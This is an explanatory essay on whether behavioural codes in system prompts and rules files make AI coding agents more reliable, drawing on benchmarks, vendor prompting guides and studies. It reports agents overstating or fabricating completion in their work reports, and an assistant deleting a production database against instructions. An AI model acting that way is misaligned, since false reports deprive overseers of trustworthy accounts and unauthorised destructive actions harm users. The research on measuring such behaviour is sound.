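# Do behavioural codes in system prompts make AI agents more reliable?

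## Behavioural codes, agents and what reliability means

A behavioural code is a set of rules in ordinary language that tells an AI agent how to behave, including how long to keep working, when to plan, what to check, what to leave alone and how to report. An agent here is a language model that calls tools and reads the results in a loop. Developers usually put the code in the system prompt, the text that precedes the conversation and is included in the model's input at every step. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code have made the practice common. Developers and researchers disagree about what these codes achieve. Some believe they improve agents' work, some expect stronger models to need fewer of them, and others regard them as advice that only outside checks can enforce.

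### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent runs. The software adds the user's request to a longer prompt and sends that prompt to the model. The model returns either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a directory, or a final message, which ends the cycle. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the prompt, tools, memory and stopping conditions. The trajectory is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run.

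The loop needs very little code. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a small research agent, Ark, with a loop of 18 lines of Python and a system prompt of 33 lines. The prompt began at 13 lines and grew as Valente saw the agent fail. For example, when the model proposed changes to files it had never opened, Valente added a line forbidding edits to any file the agent had not read in the current run. Many behavioural codes probably grow this way, as developers add rules in response to failures.

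A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness sends the system prompt again with each one. The wording of the behavioural code stays fixed while the text around it grows. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the conversation is about to exceed the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. A rule that the developer wrote before the task existed must therefore still apply hundreds of steps later, alongside test logs and error messages that the developer never saw.

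Even a low failure rate per step can make a breach likely over a long run. If a rule applies at each of 300 steps and the agent follows it 99% of the time, with each step independent of the rest, the chance of a run without a breach is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

Agents can also receive similar text from a rules file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which they load from the project's directory at the start of a session. According to Anthropic, Claude Code passes CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message directly after the system prompt. Codex also passes the user's standing instructions as a user message, and OpenAI's interface gives user messages less weight than system or developer messages. The same rule could therefore have more or less influence depending on where it appears in the prompt.

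Here is an invented code of four lines, of the sort a developer might put in either place:

1. Keep working until the task is done.
2. Write a plan before making the first change.
3. Claim success only with evidence, such as test output.
4. Ask before deleting anything.

### What developers write in rules files

Real files mix these lines with much else, and it helps to separate four kinds of content. Facts about the project give the agent information it could not guess, such as the command that builds the software. Rules of conduct describe how to work in general, as line 1 does. Planning and checking habits prescribe steps in the work, as in lines 2 and 3. Prohibitions forbid an action, either altogether or, as in line 4, until somebody agrees to it. Facts are not part of a behavioural code, so if an agent does better with a rules file, the improvement may come from the build command rather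 than the code.

The largest count of individual rules comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, who also ran agents with and without such files. They collected 679 public files, 486 of them CLAUDE.md files and 193 .cursorrules files, the equivalent for the code editor Cursor. They extracted 42,199 rules, dropped duplicates and fragments shorter than 30 characters, and capped each repository at 200 rules so no single project could dominate. A language model sorted the remaining 25,532 rules into six categories.

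| Category | Share of rules | Example or typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Project-specific | 64.9% | "API key is in .env" |
| Behaviour or persona | 10.8% | "think step by step" |
| Tool or process | 8.9% | "run tests before committing" |
| Code style | 6.5% | formatting conventions |
| Architecture | 5.8% | "use the repository pattern" |
| Safety | 3.0% | "do not modify unrelated files" |

Behaviour, process and safety rules together make up 22.7% of the total. Style and architecture rules concern the code the agent writes more than how it goes about the work. Most rules files are therefore not mainly behavioural codes, although the survey counts rules rather than files, and a minority of files may consist almost entirely of behavioural rules. *Agent READMEs*, a separate survey of 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories, classified content by type of instruction and found a similar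 pattern. Implementation details (69.9%), architecture (67.7%) and build and run commands (62.3%) were common, while security appeared in only 14.5%.

The sizes of the small categories in the table are uncertain. The classifier agreed with human labels on 87% of a sample of 200 rules, and errors at that rate could noticeably change a category that holds 3% of the total. Zhang and colleagues' length filter also removed short prohibitions. It would have discarded "Ask before deleting anything.", which has 29 characters.

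### Task completion

People call an agent reliable when it finishes its tasks, when it does so every time, when it keeps to its rules, or when its reports are true. In practice, an agent can have some of these properties without the others, so each needs its own measure.

Task completion is the share of tasks whose result passes a check. For coding agents, the best-known check is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The original SWE-bench of 2023 drew on resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept the 500 that passed. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, but not the tests. Some tests fail until the agent fixes the issue. Others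 already pass and must still pass afterwards, to check that the change broke nothing else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. Its reviewers had audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original fixes or issue texts from memory. By September 2026 the top score had reached 97.00%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). Scores on a successor, SWE-bench Pro, also rose quickly, and the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of tasks on the corrected edition that *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents.

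The ceiling is the more serious problem for anyone testing a behavioural code, because no wording can improve the result on a task the agent already solves without the code. In pilot runs by Zhang and colleagues, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 always solved 47% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and never solved 27%, whatever the rules file contained. Near-saturated benchmarks have some use for testing weaker models and for comparing cost or time. Smaller, cheaper and open-weight systems still score between 52.9% and 88.2% on the hard portion of SWE-Bench Pro V2.

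### Consistency and pass^k

A score from a single run doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, proposed a way to measure this in *τ-bench*. In their benchmark, the agent serves customers of a shop or an airline, played by a second language model. The agent must follow a policy document and can use tools to read and change a database. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires.

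Their measure, pass^k, is the probability that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three successes in four attempts, pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5. The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On the same record pass@2 is 1, because any two of the four attempts include a success. Programmers who can test several candidate solutions and keep the best may reasonably care about pass@k. A customer who wants a refund gets one attempt.

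The difference grows quickly with the number of attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row, while its pass@8 is almost exactly 1.

The figure of 0.43 holds only if the agent has the same 90% chance on every task. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 0.90. Real agents fall between these two cases. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models that Yao and colleagues tested, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts in the shop and had a pass^8 of about 25%. With the same chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. Much of its failure therefore came from tasks it rarely or never solved, and the rest from inconsistency on tasks it could solve. A rule about checking one's work seems more likely to help with the inconsistency.

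Those scores are now out of date. Frontier models routinely exceed 80% on single attempts in the benchmark's older domains, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. In March 2026 the company added a harder banking domain, in which the agent must search 698 documents for the policies that apply. GPT-5.5 later scored 37.4% on single attempts in that domain and 20.6% on pass^4. Qwen3.8 Max now ranks first with 51.3% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking.

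The benchmark has also had faults. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an outside audit found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Sierra included many corrections in the 2026 edition, *τ³-Bench*, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, describes remaining tasks that no agent can solve and a method of combining scores that overstates some models' performance.

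Because pass^k rises with ability as well as consistency, Rabanser and colleagues use a score that measures only consistency. The score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 0 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.64 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. They tested 15 models with five runs per task and found low consistency throughout. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Their overall reliability score, which also covers robustness to rephrased requests and the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases.

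### Compliance

Compliance is the share of occasions on which a rule applied and the agent followed it. A high completion score does not guarantee compliance. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent in their benchmark can return an order without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires, and still be scored as successful because the database ends up in the correct state. An agent can also comply without finishing the task. Under the invented code, an agent that asks before deleting a file and gets no answer has obeyed line 4, but the task stays unfinished.

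Rabanser and colleagues measure compliance as the share of tasks without a violation, so a task in which no rule came under pressure counts in the agent's favour. The newest frontier models do markedly better than older ones on this measure, but it is less informative about what they do when following a rule would keep them from reaching the goal. Averages can also hide the most serious violations. Rabanser and colleagues cite the AI assistant of Replit, a coding platform, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An agent that breaks such a rule once in a thousand runs can have an excellent compliance rate and may still be unfit for the job.

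### Truthful reporting

The last measure compares the agent's account of its work with the trajectory. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents review tasks with a set of files they had to read. Agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

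When agents misreport their work, they mostly overstate what they completed. *AgentSWE* (2026) checked the final reports of agents that built or improved other agents, and counted a report as unsupported only if the record contradicted it. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that agents' reports deserve more trust when they admit failure than when they claim success.

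Asking for evidence, as line 3 does, may not be enough, because an agent's evidence can cover less than it claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classed 235 claims, or 69.3% of its collection, as overstatements of success. In one case, an agent had to ensure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete", but its code skipped the indexes on tables whose keys were already in the new form. Similarly, when Valente's Ark renamed a function, the visible tests passed, but one module still used the old name and the hidden tests failed. It would have been accurate to report that the visible tests passed, but not that the rename was complete.

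## The case that a written code makes agents more reliable

People who favour behavioural codes argue that agents often fail by stopping too early, even when the model could do the rest of the work. Valente's Ark, for example, could probably have found the module it missed by searching for the old function name before it stopped. On this view, developers can prevent many such failures by telling the model what counts as finished, which takes a few sentences and no new training.

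A written code could plausibly make agents more reliable by making them less likely to end a run before the work is done. A chat model usually answers and then waits for the user. That works in a conversation, but in an agent loop a message without a tool call ends the run. If the model writes "I'll now run the tests" and includes no tool call, the tests never run. A rule that made such messages rarer would raise task completion without making the model any better at programming.

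### The GPT-4.1 reminders

The best-known figures supporting this view come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to a model that the company released in April 2025 and has since replaced several times. OpenAI recommended including three reminders, the third optional, in every agent's system prompt.

| Reminder | Core wording | Intended change in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" | Fewer final messages before the work is done |
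| Tool use | "do NOT guess or make up an answer" | More calls that read files before the model answers or edits |
| Planning | "plan extensively before each function call" | Written reasoning between tool calls |

According to OpenAI, the model followed these instructions closely, and they raised its score on an internal run of SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%". The company described the result as a change from a "chatbot-like state" to a much more "eager" agent. It also reported that prompting the model to plan explicitly raised the pass rate by 4%. For comparison, moving the tool descriptions out of the prompt and into a dedicated field of OpenAI's interface raised it by 2%.

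OpenAI did not state whether these were percentage points or relative changes. According to the guide, the model's best score on the benchmark was 55%. If the run with the reminders reached that score, a rise of 20 points would mean a baseline of 35% and 100 more solved tasks, while a relative rise of 20% would mean a baseline of about 46% and about 46 more solved tasks.

The company also left out the baseline prompt and the number of runs. A baseline with no instructions about agent work would leave much more room for improvement than a prompt written by an experienced developer. With one run of 500 tasks per prompt, the standard error of the difference would be at most about three percentage points. A rise of 20%, on either reading, is hard to attribute to chance, but the 4% gain from planning could be partly noise.

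The score of 55% came from a much longer prompt, which contained an eight-step workflow, instructions to test the code many times, and a warning that hidden tests existed. The warning is information about the benchmark rather than a rule of conduct, so the 55% does not measure the effect of a behavioural code alone.

OpenAI published one response that shows the intended behaviour. The user's bug report was little more than the misspelt word "Typerror". The model wrote that the report was too vague and listed the missing details. A chatbot would probably have stopped there, but the model also wrote that it would search the project and, in the same response, issued a command to list the files, so the loop continued.

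GPT-4.1 did not reason internally before answering, and the planning reminder prompted it to work through the problem in visible text. Later reasoning models already work through problems before answering, so the 4% gain may not carry over to them. Consistent with this explanation, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) repeats the planning text almost word for word as advice for a mode in which the model does not reason before it answers.

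### What the current guides ask for

In November 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 could end long tasks before reaching a complete solution, and called this behaviour "promptable". Its remedy was a longer version of the persistence reminder written for an earlier model. The longer version included an instruction to carry changes through to verification and not to stop at analysis or partial fixes.

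OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* still suggests behavioural instructions for the company's current models. When the user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation, so the suggested prompt tells it to take that step itself if the step is authorised and within the task. Another passage tells the model to check, before it ends its turn, that the work satisfies every part of the request. OpenAI says the prompts address behaviour it has seen in these models, but gives no figures for their effect.

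The same guidance lists when the agent should stop and ask. These occasions include a significant change in the scope of the task, a decision that the user needs to make, and any irreversible or destructive action. Such text allows the agent to take routine steps without interrupting the user over each one, but requires it to ask before deleting anything. A persistence rule without that requirement could lead an agent to take a step that a developer would want to approve first.

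Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes a very similar failure. Deep into a long session, the model occasionally ends its turn by promising to run something without making the tool call. Anthropic suggests a reminder to check the last paragraph before finishing and, if it is a plan, a question or a promise, to do that work immediately. The reminder also includes the fact that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions, which the model may have no other way of knowing.

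Anthropic's guide describes two other cases in which a model can do something but doesn't. Some harnesses show a countdown of the remaining context, which in very long sessions can lead the model to trim its work or suggest starting afresh. Anthropic advises hiding the countdown or telling the model it has plenty of context left. The second case involves a tool that lets an agent message the user during a run. Fable 5 rarely calls it if the system prompt doesn't mention it.

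The strongest argument for a written code may be that some rules carry information a model cannot work out from the task. OpenAI and Anthropic have recommended nearly opposite rules for the same situation. Suppose a user asks "should we do x?" and the answer is yes. Under the persistence text for GPT-5.1, the model should go ahead and do x. Under Anthropic's text for Fable 5, the model should treat the question as a request for an assessment, report its findings and stop. Either rule could suit a particular product. A more capable model would follow either rule better, but it would still need to know which one the developer had chosen.

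### Instructions about reporting

Anthropic's most striking claim is that one of its recommendations "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports even on tasks designed to elicit them" in its tests. The company recommends that Fable 5 check each claim against a tool result from the session before reporting progress on a long run. The model should report only work it can point to evidence for, say explicitly when something is unverified, and include the output when tests fail.

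The instruction could plausibly work because the test logs and command outputs are usually still in the model's context when it writes its report. The model can check a claim by looking back at them, without doing any new work. The instruction might fail after compaction, when some of those results may survive only in a summary or not at all.

Anthropic did not publish the rate of fabricated reports without the instruction, the number of tasks, or its definition of a fabricated report. The definition matters because agents more often overstate real work than invent results. The rule about unverified work addresses overstatement in principle, but Anthropic's claim does not show how much the rule reduces it.

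Anthropic also advises developers to explain the reason for a request. Its template states the larger task, who it is for and what the result will let them do. The company says Fable 5 tends to perform better when it understands the intent behind a request, because it can connect the task to relevant information instead of guessing the purpose. During a long run, a stated purpose could help with choices that no rule anticipated. Anthropic gives no measurements to support this advice, and it warns in the same guide that instructions written for older models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5.

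### Codes written by automatic search

Research on automatic prompt optimisation provides more open evidence. These methods search for better prompt text without changing the model's weights, usually by having a language model study past runs and propose changes. Researchers then score the text on tasks that were not used in the search. If the score rises while the model stays the same, the added text is the likely cause.

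Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one of the most widely used methods. GEPA starts with a simple prompt and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a prompt from a pool of candidates and runs it on a small batch of training tasks.
2. A language model reads the runs, the scores and any feedback, such as error messages, and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, it joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a larger validation set.

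GEPA chooses which prompt to build on by sampling from those that lead on at least one validation task, rather than always taking the one with the best average. It favours prompts that lead on more tasks. This keeps the search from using its whole budget on small changes to one early success.

Over six sets of tasks, the average held-out score rose from 53.0 to 65.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini and from 45.2 to 54.9 with the small open model Qwen3 8B. Prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9.0 points. But most of the tasks were question answering, fact checking and mathematics rather than long agent runs. Some of the starting prompts also contained very little detail. One was a single sentence naming the inputs and the output, which GEPA expanded into a full explanation of the task.

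*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called ACE, which gives agents a "playbook" of short lessons learned from earlier attempts. One model attempts the tasks, another draws lessons from the successes and errors, and a third adds those lessons to the playbook. Adding entries avoids the problem that a model can lose most of its notes if it rewrites them all at every step. In one case, a single rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no notes.

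The main test was AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated applications such as email. The table shows results on held-out tasks from AppWorld's normal set. Each figure averages the share of individual tasks completed and the share of scenarios in which the agent completed every task.

| Model | No learned text | GEPA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.3 | 54.8 | 70.3 |
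| GPT-5.1 | 54.2 | 56.2 | 60.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.4 | 45.0 | 50.3 |

With ACE, DeepSeek-V3.1's score on AppWorld, including the harder tasks, rose from 42.4 to 59.4. On the normal tasks, its scenario score rose from 42.9% to 64.3%. The scenario score is the closer of the two measures to reliability, because a single failure makes the whole scenario count as failed. ACE's gains with the other two models were about a third as large, though GPT-5.1 started from almost the same score, so a result with one model does not reliably predict the result with another.

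Much of ACE's improvement may come from facts rather than rules of conduct, because its playbooks contain ready-made code and details of AppWorld's applications as well as general strategies. The lessons also depend on good feedback. When ACE updated its playbook during a financial labelling test without correct answers to learn from, DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

### Rules that transfer to new projects

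Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing conduct alone in *XRepoSkill*. They derived rules that state what an agent should do and when, with project-specific names and paths removed. They used a public collection of runs in which 12 models had each attempted the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified with the same harness. They paired a successful run with a failed run on the same issue, found the first important difference between them, and used a language model to propose rules from what happened after it.

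Each rule came with a short program that checks whether a run followed it. For the rule "run the failing test before editing any file", the program checks whether a test run precedes the first edit. Guo and colleagues could then compare success rates with and without the behaviour, using

gain = Σ wⱼ (aⱼ/n₁ⱼ − cⱼ/n₀ⱼ) / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = n₁ⱼn₀ⱼ / (n₁ⱼ + n₀ⱼ).

For issue j, n₁ⱼ runs followed the rule and aⱼ of them succeeded, while n₀ⱼ runs did not follow it and cⱼ of them succeeded. Suppose eight of an issue's twelve runs followed the rule and six of those succeeded, while one of the other four succeeded. The difference in success rates is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the issue's weight is 8 × 4 / 12, or about 2.7. The calculation leaves out the pairs of runs that produced the rule.

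Comparing runs within each issue prevents easy issues from making a rule look useful. But a stronger model may test first more often and also succeed more often for other reasons, so the gain cannot show that following the rule causes success.

The held-out test is better evidence, because it compared the same model with and without the rules. Guo and colleagues kept only behaviours found in at least two projects, and tested the rules on projects absent from the original runs. On DeepSWE, which has 113 long programming tasks, the rules increased the share of tasks solved by 10.3 percentage points, or about 12 tasks. The rules also beat the best rival method by 5.0 points. The rival methods added learned text too, so their lower scores suggest that the content of the rules mattered. The rules came entirely from Python projects but also helped with other languages.

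This is probably the best published support for the view that general rules of conduct can help an agent finish more work. However, the set-up differs importantly from an ordinary system prompt because the model first selected the relevant rules for each issue, given the evidence for each rule, and the harness placed them in the first user message. A fixed code applies every rule to every task, including tasks for which some rules are useless.

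### Where the search fails

Other recent results are much less favourable. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, built an automated process that could edit every part of a coding agent's harness while the model, GPT-5.4, stayed fixed. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the pass rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The researchers then tested the new components separately. The tools, the long-term memory and the code that controls the agent's context and error recovery each raised the original harness's score, but the new system prompt lowered it.

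ACE did no better in the same study. Its playbook scored 68.9% on Terminal-Bench 2, slightly below the original harness, even though ACE had learned from those tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which it had not practised on, it scored 74.6%, against 75.2% for the original harness. These differences are small, but ACE did not repeat the large gains it had made on AppWorld.

A search can also produce rules that fit only the tasks used in the search. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used GEPA to tune the prompt of an agent running GPT-5.5 on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench. The pass rate on those tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. When they added 10 new tasks, the tuned agent scored 54.5% on the full set and the original agent scored 56.8%. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, and much of it was lessons about particular tasks.

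With two trials per task, the final gap is one trial out of 44. Judging by the figures, the tuned agent succeeded in 7 of 20 trials on the new tasks and the original in 10 of 20, which is still a small sample. The researchers also work for a company whose competing optimiser came first in their comparison. Their description of the overgrown prompt is more informative than the scores. Developers who add a line after every failure could produce a similar document by hand.

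Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents*, evolved complete rules files. In ten repetitions with GPT-4.1 mini on short programming tasks, the average pass rate was 50.2% both with the evolved rules and without rules. The search rewarded shorter code and did not reward a higher pass rate, only penalised a lower one, so this result counts less against codes than it seems to. The evolved rules did shorten the average solution, from 32.5 lines to 24.3. On 100 real software issues, the agent solved 33 without rules, 34 with the evolved rules and only 19 with a public, hand-written file. A difference of one issue means little, but the result for the hand-written file suggests that an unsuitable code can do considerable harm.

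### The vendors' missing methods

The main weakness of this case is that its most impressive figures come from companies that have not published how they ran their tests. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI compared its three reminders with a sensible prompt or almost no prompt, or how often Fable 5 fabricated reports before Anthropic added the audit. Companies may also publish only the prompts that worked. Both firms sell the models they tested and benefit when customers get good results, so they have reason to test carefully but also to present the results favourably.

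Supporters can reply that the companies test at a scale outsiders cannot match. They can run large internal test suites many times, and they see how agents fail in many customers' products. OpenAI says its GPT-5.1 advice comes from extensive internal testing and from work with partners building production agents, where small changes to a prompt often produce large gains in reliability. It also matters that two competitors, working with different models, both report that agents stop too early and both recommend prompt instructions against it.

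That agreement is good evidence that the failure is real, but weaker evidence of how much the remedy helps, because many runs reduce random error but cannot correct for a poor baseline or selective reporting. The companies could settle much of the doubt by publishing the baseline prompt, the number of runs and the result for each task, which they could do without revealing how they train their models. OpenAI told developers that no advice suits every case and that they should build their own evaluations to check whether a change to the prompt helps.

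## The case that stronger models need fewer written rules

People who think stronger models need fewer written rules see most behavioural codes as temporary fixes for weaknesses that later training removes. For example, developers may tell a model to keep going because it stops too early, but the rule becomes unnecessary once a newer model no longer has that problem. They add that leaving an old rule in the prompt can do harm, because a capable model may follow it where its own judgement would have been better.

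Proponents' best-known example is Claude Code. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the product's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

### How a helpful rule becomes harmful

Anthropic illustrates the change with a rule about code comments. In the old prompt, it told the model to "default to writing no comments" and limited comments to one short line. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, for instance when very complex code needed a longer explanation. In the new prompt, it asks for code that "reads like the surrounding code" and matches its comment density, naming and idiom. That is still a rule of conduct, but it leaves the model to work out how many comments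 a particular file needs.

Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison about a similar problem in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). When the team reviewed its prompt, it found instructions that were right about 90% of the time. One was to always verify changes to a user interface, which makes little sense when somebody wants a quick correction to one line of text. The team reworded it to explain why testing the server alone is not enough and to ask the model to run the application after larger changes. Wu conceded that this version is probably not good either, because it doesn't define what counts as a large change.

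Some simple arithmetic shows how training could turn such a rule from a help into a hindrance. Let r be the share of cases in which the rule gives the right action, m the share in which the model would choose correctly without it, and f the share in which the model follows the rule. If the model follows the rule equally often whether it is right or wrong, the rule changes the share of correct actions by

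f(r − m).

Suppose a rule gives the right action in 90% of cases (r = 0.9) and the model always follows it (f = 1). A model that would be right 70% of the time without the rule (m = 0.7) gains 20 percentage points, while a model that would be right 97% of the time (m = 0.97) loses seven. Models that follow instructions more closely have a higher f, so they lose more when the rule is worse than their own judgement. A model with good judgement can avoid some of the loss by ignoring the rule where it obviously doesn't fit.

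Rules can also contradict each other. In transcripts from its own staff, Anthropic found single requests containing both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The conflicting instructions came from the system prompt, the user and the agent's skills, which are files of instructions that the agent opens when it judges them relevant. Claude could usually tell what the user wanted, but it had to reason more before acting. A test that counts only finished tasks may miss the extra time and tokens this takes.

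Anthropic also removed examples. Earlier Claude models used tools better when the prompt showed them how, but the company found that examples limit its newest models to a narrow range of approaches. It now puts more effort into designing the tools. For example, if a to-do list's status field accepts only "pending", "in_progress" and "completed", those options largely show how to use the list.

### OpenAI's advice on shorter prompts

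OpenAI gives developers much the same advice. *Using GPT-5.5* recommends starting with the smallest prompt that meets the product's needs and removing step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. OpenAI explains that older prompts often specified too much of the process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, the same instructions can add noise, narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical.

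OpenAI suggests describing the desired result instead of telling the model to inspect one record, then another, then compare every field. In its customer-service example, success means that the agent bases its decision on the policy and account data, completes any permitted action before replying, and asks for missing evidence. OpenAI reserves words such as "always" and "never" for rules that must hold in every case, including safety rules. It still recommends stopping conditions and specific commands for checking code. Of the four lines in the invented behavioural code, the one requiring a plan before the first change would be the most likely to be removed.

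OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that, in a sample of internal runs, coding agents with leaner system prompts scored roughly 10–15% higher and used 41–66% fewer tokens. OpenAI calls these ranges directional, and advises developers to remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerun the same tests. The figures do not separate the effect of removing conduct rules from that of removing repeated text and examples. They also do not show that the gain came from the model's strength, because OpenAI did not report results for the same cut on an older model such as GPT-4.1, which might also have improved.

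Anthropic calls older instructions too prescriptive for Fable 5 and suggests removing them where the model does better without them. For example, developers used to ask models to write out their reasoning, as OpenAI's planning reminder for GPT-4.1 did. On Fable 5, an instruction to reproduce internal reasoning in the response can trigger a refusal, after which the system may pass the request to the older Opus 4.8. A developer who left such an instruction in place could unknowingly get a weaker model.

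Companies have also begun to write different prompts for different models. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, reports that Codex's prompt for GPT-5.2 contained a rule against committing changes and instructions not to add unrequested extras. The prompt for GPT-5.5 dropped both but expanded a section on personality. Another agent, OpenCode, chooses among nine base prompts according to the model's name.

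### The 25-word limit

In April 2026 Anthropic found that a rule in Claude Code's system prompt had made its models worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Opus 4.7 wrote more text than its predecessor, which helped it on hard problems but used more tokens. While preparing the product for the new model, Anthropic added an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and the company shipped the change with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

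Anthropic was already investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse. On 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and on 26 March it had introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

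The investigators then removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after its release. It concluded that the limit, combined with other prompt changes, had hurt coding quality.

Anthropic did not say whether the 3% drop was relative or in percentage points. One low score among many evaluations can arise by chance, but that is less likely here because both models' scores dropped. The harm is also plausible because a tight word limit would hurt a model that solves hard problems partly by writing more.

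This is good evidence that a short, reasonable-looking rule can damage a strong model's work. It also weakens Anthropic's later claim about the 80% cut. If weeks of testing missed the harm from adding a rule, similar tests could miss the harm from deleting one. Anthropic promised stricter controls after April, including a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever the prompt changes, continued line-by-line ablation and gradual releases. It may therefore have tested the July cut more rigorously than the word limit, but it has not published the results.

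### What the coding evaluations could miss

A loss can be real and still too small to measure. Suppose an agent passes 80% of tasks and a shorter prompt lowers that to about 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.03² ≈ 2,800

independent runs with each prompt. Using the same tasks for both prompts can reduce the number. Anthropic has not said how many runs it made or how large a loss they could have detected.

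The choice of tasks also matters. Wu told Willison that the team mainly optimises for capability, such as whether Claude can fix a bug and pass the tests when given the code and a full description of the task. The team is still building evaluations of behaviour, such as whether Claude stops after two of five parts to ask if it should continue. When Willison asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt change improved the output, Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence".

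Anthropic originally wrote strong rules partly to prevent disasters such as deleted files. Suppose removing a prohibition leads to one destructive action in every 1,000 runs. There would then be about a 61% chance (0.999^500) that a test of 500 runs included none. Even if one occurred, the agent could still pass if the deleted file had nothing to do with the task. A stable score on coding tests is fairly good evidence that the old rules were not helping agents write working code, but much weaker evidence about compliance or truthful reporting.

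### Where the deleted text went

Some of what Anthropic cut from the system prompt still exists elsewhere. Anthropic moved its instructions for verification and code review into skills, and put guidance about tools in the tools' own descriptions. The agent must search for the full definitions of some tools before it can use them. The 80% therefore measures the reduction in text sent with every request, and the reduction in rules available to the agent is probably smaller.

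Moving a rule into a skill creates a new way for it to fail, because the agent has to decide to open the skill file. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, measured this with rules that developers had added to real skills. They ran four agents on 80 tasks in which the new rule named something specific, such as a command or file, and recorded whether the agent took the required action. The added rules improved the agents' results only about half as much when the agents had to choose whether to load the skill as when its text was already in the prompt.

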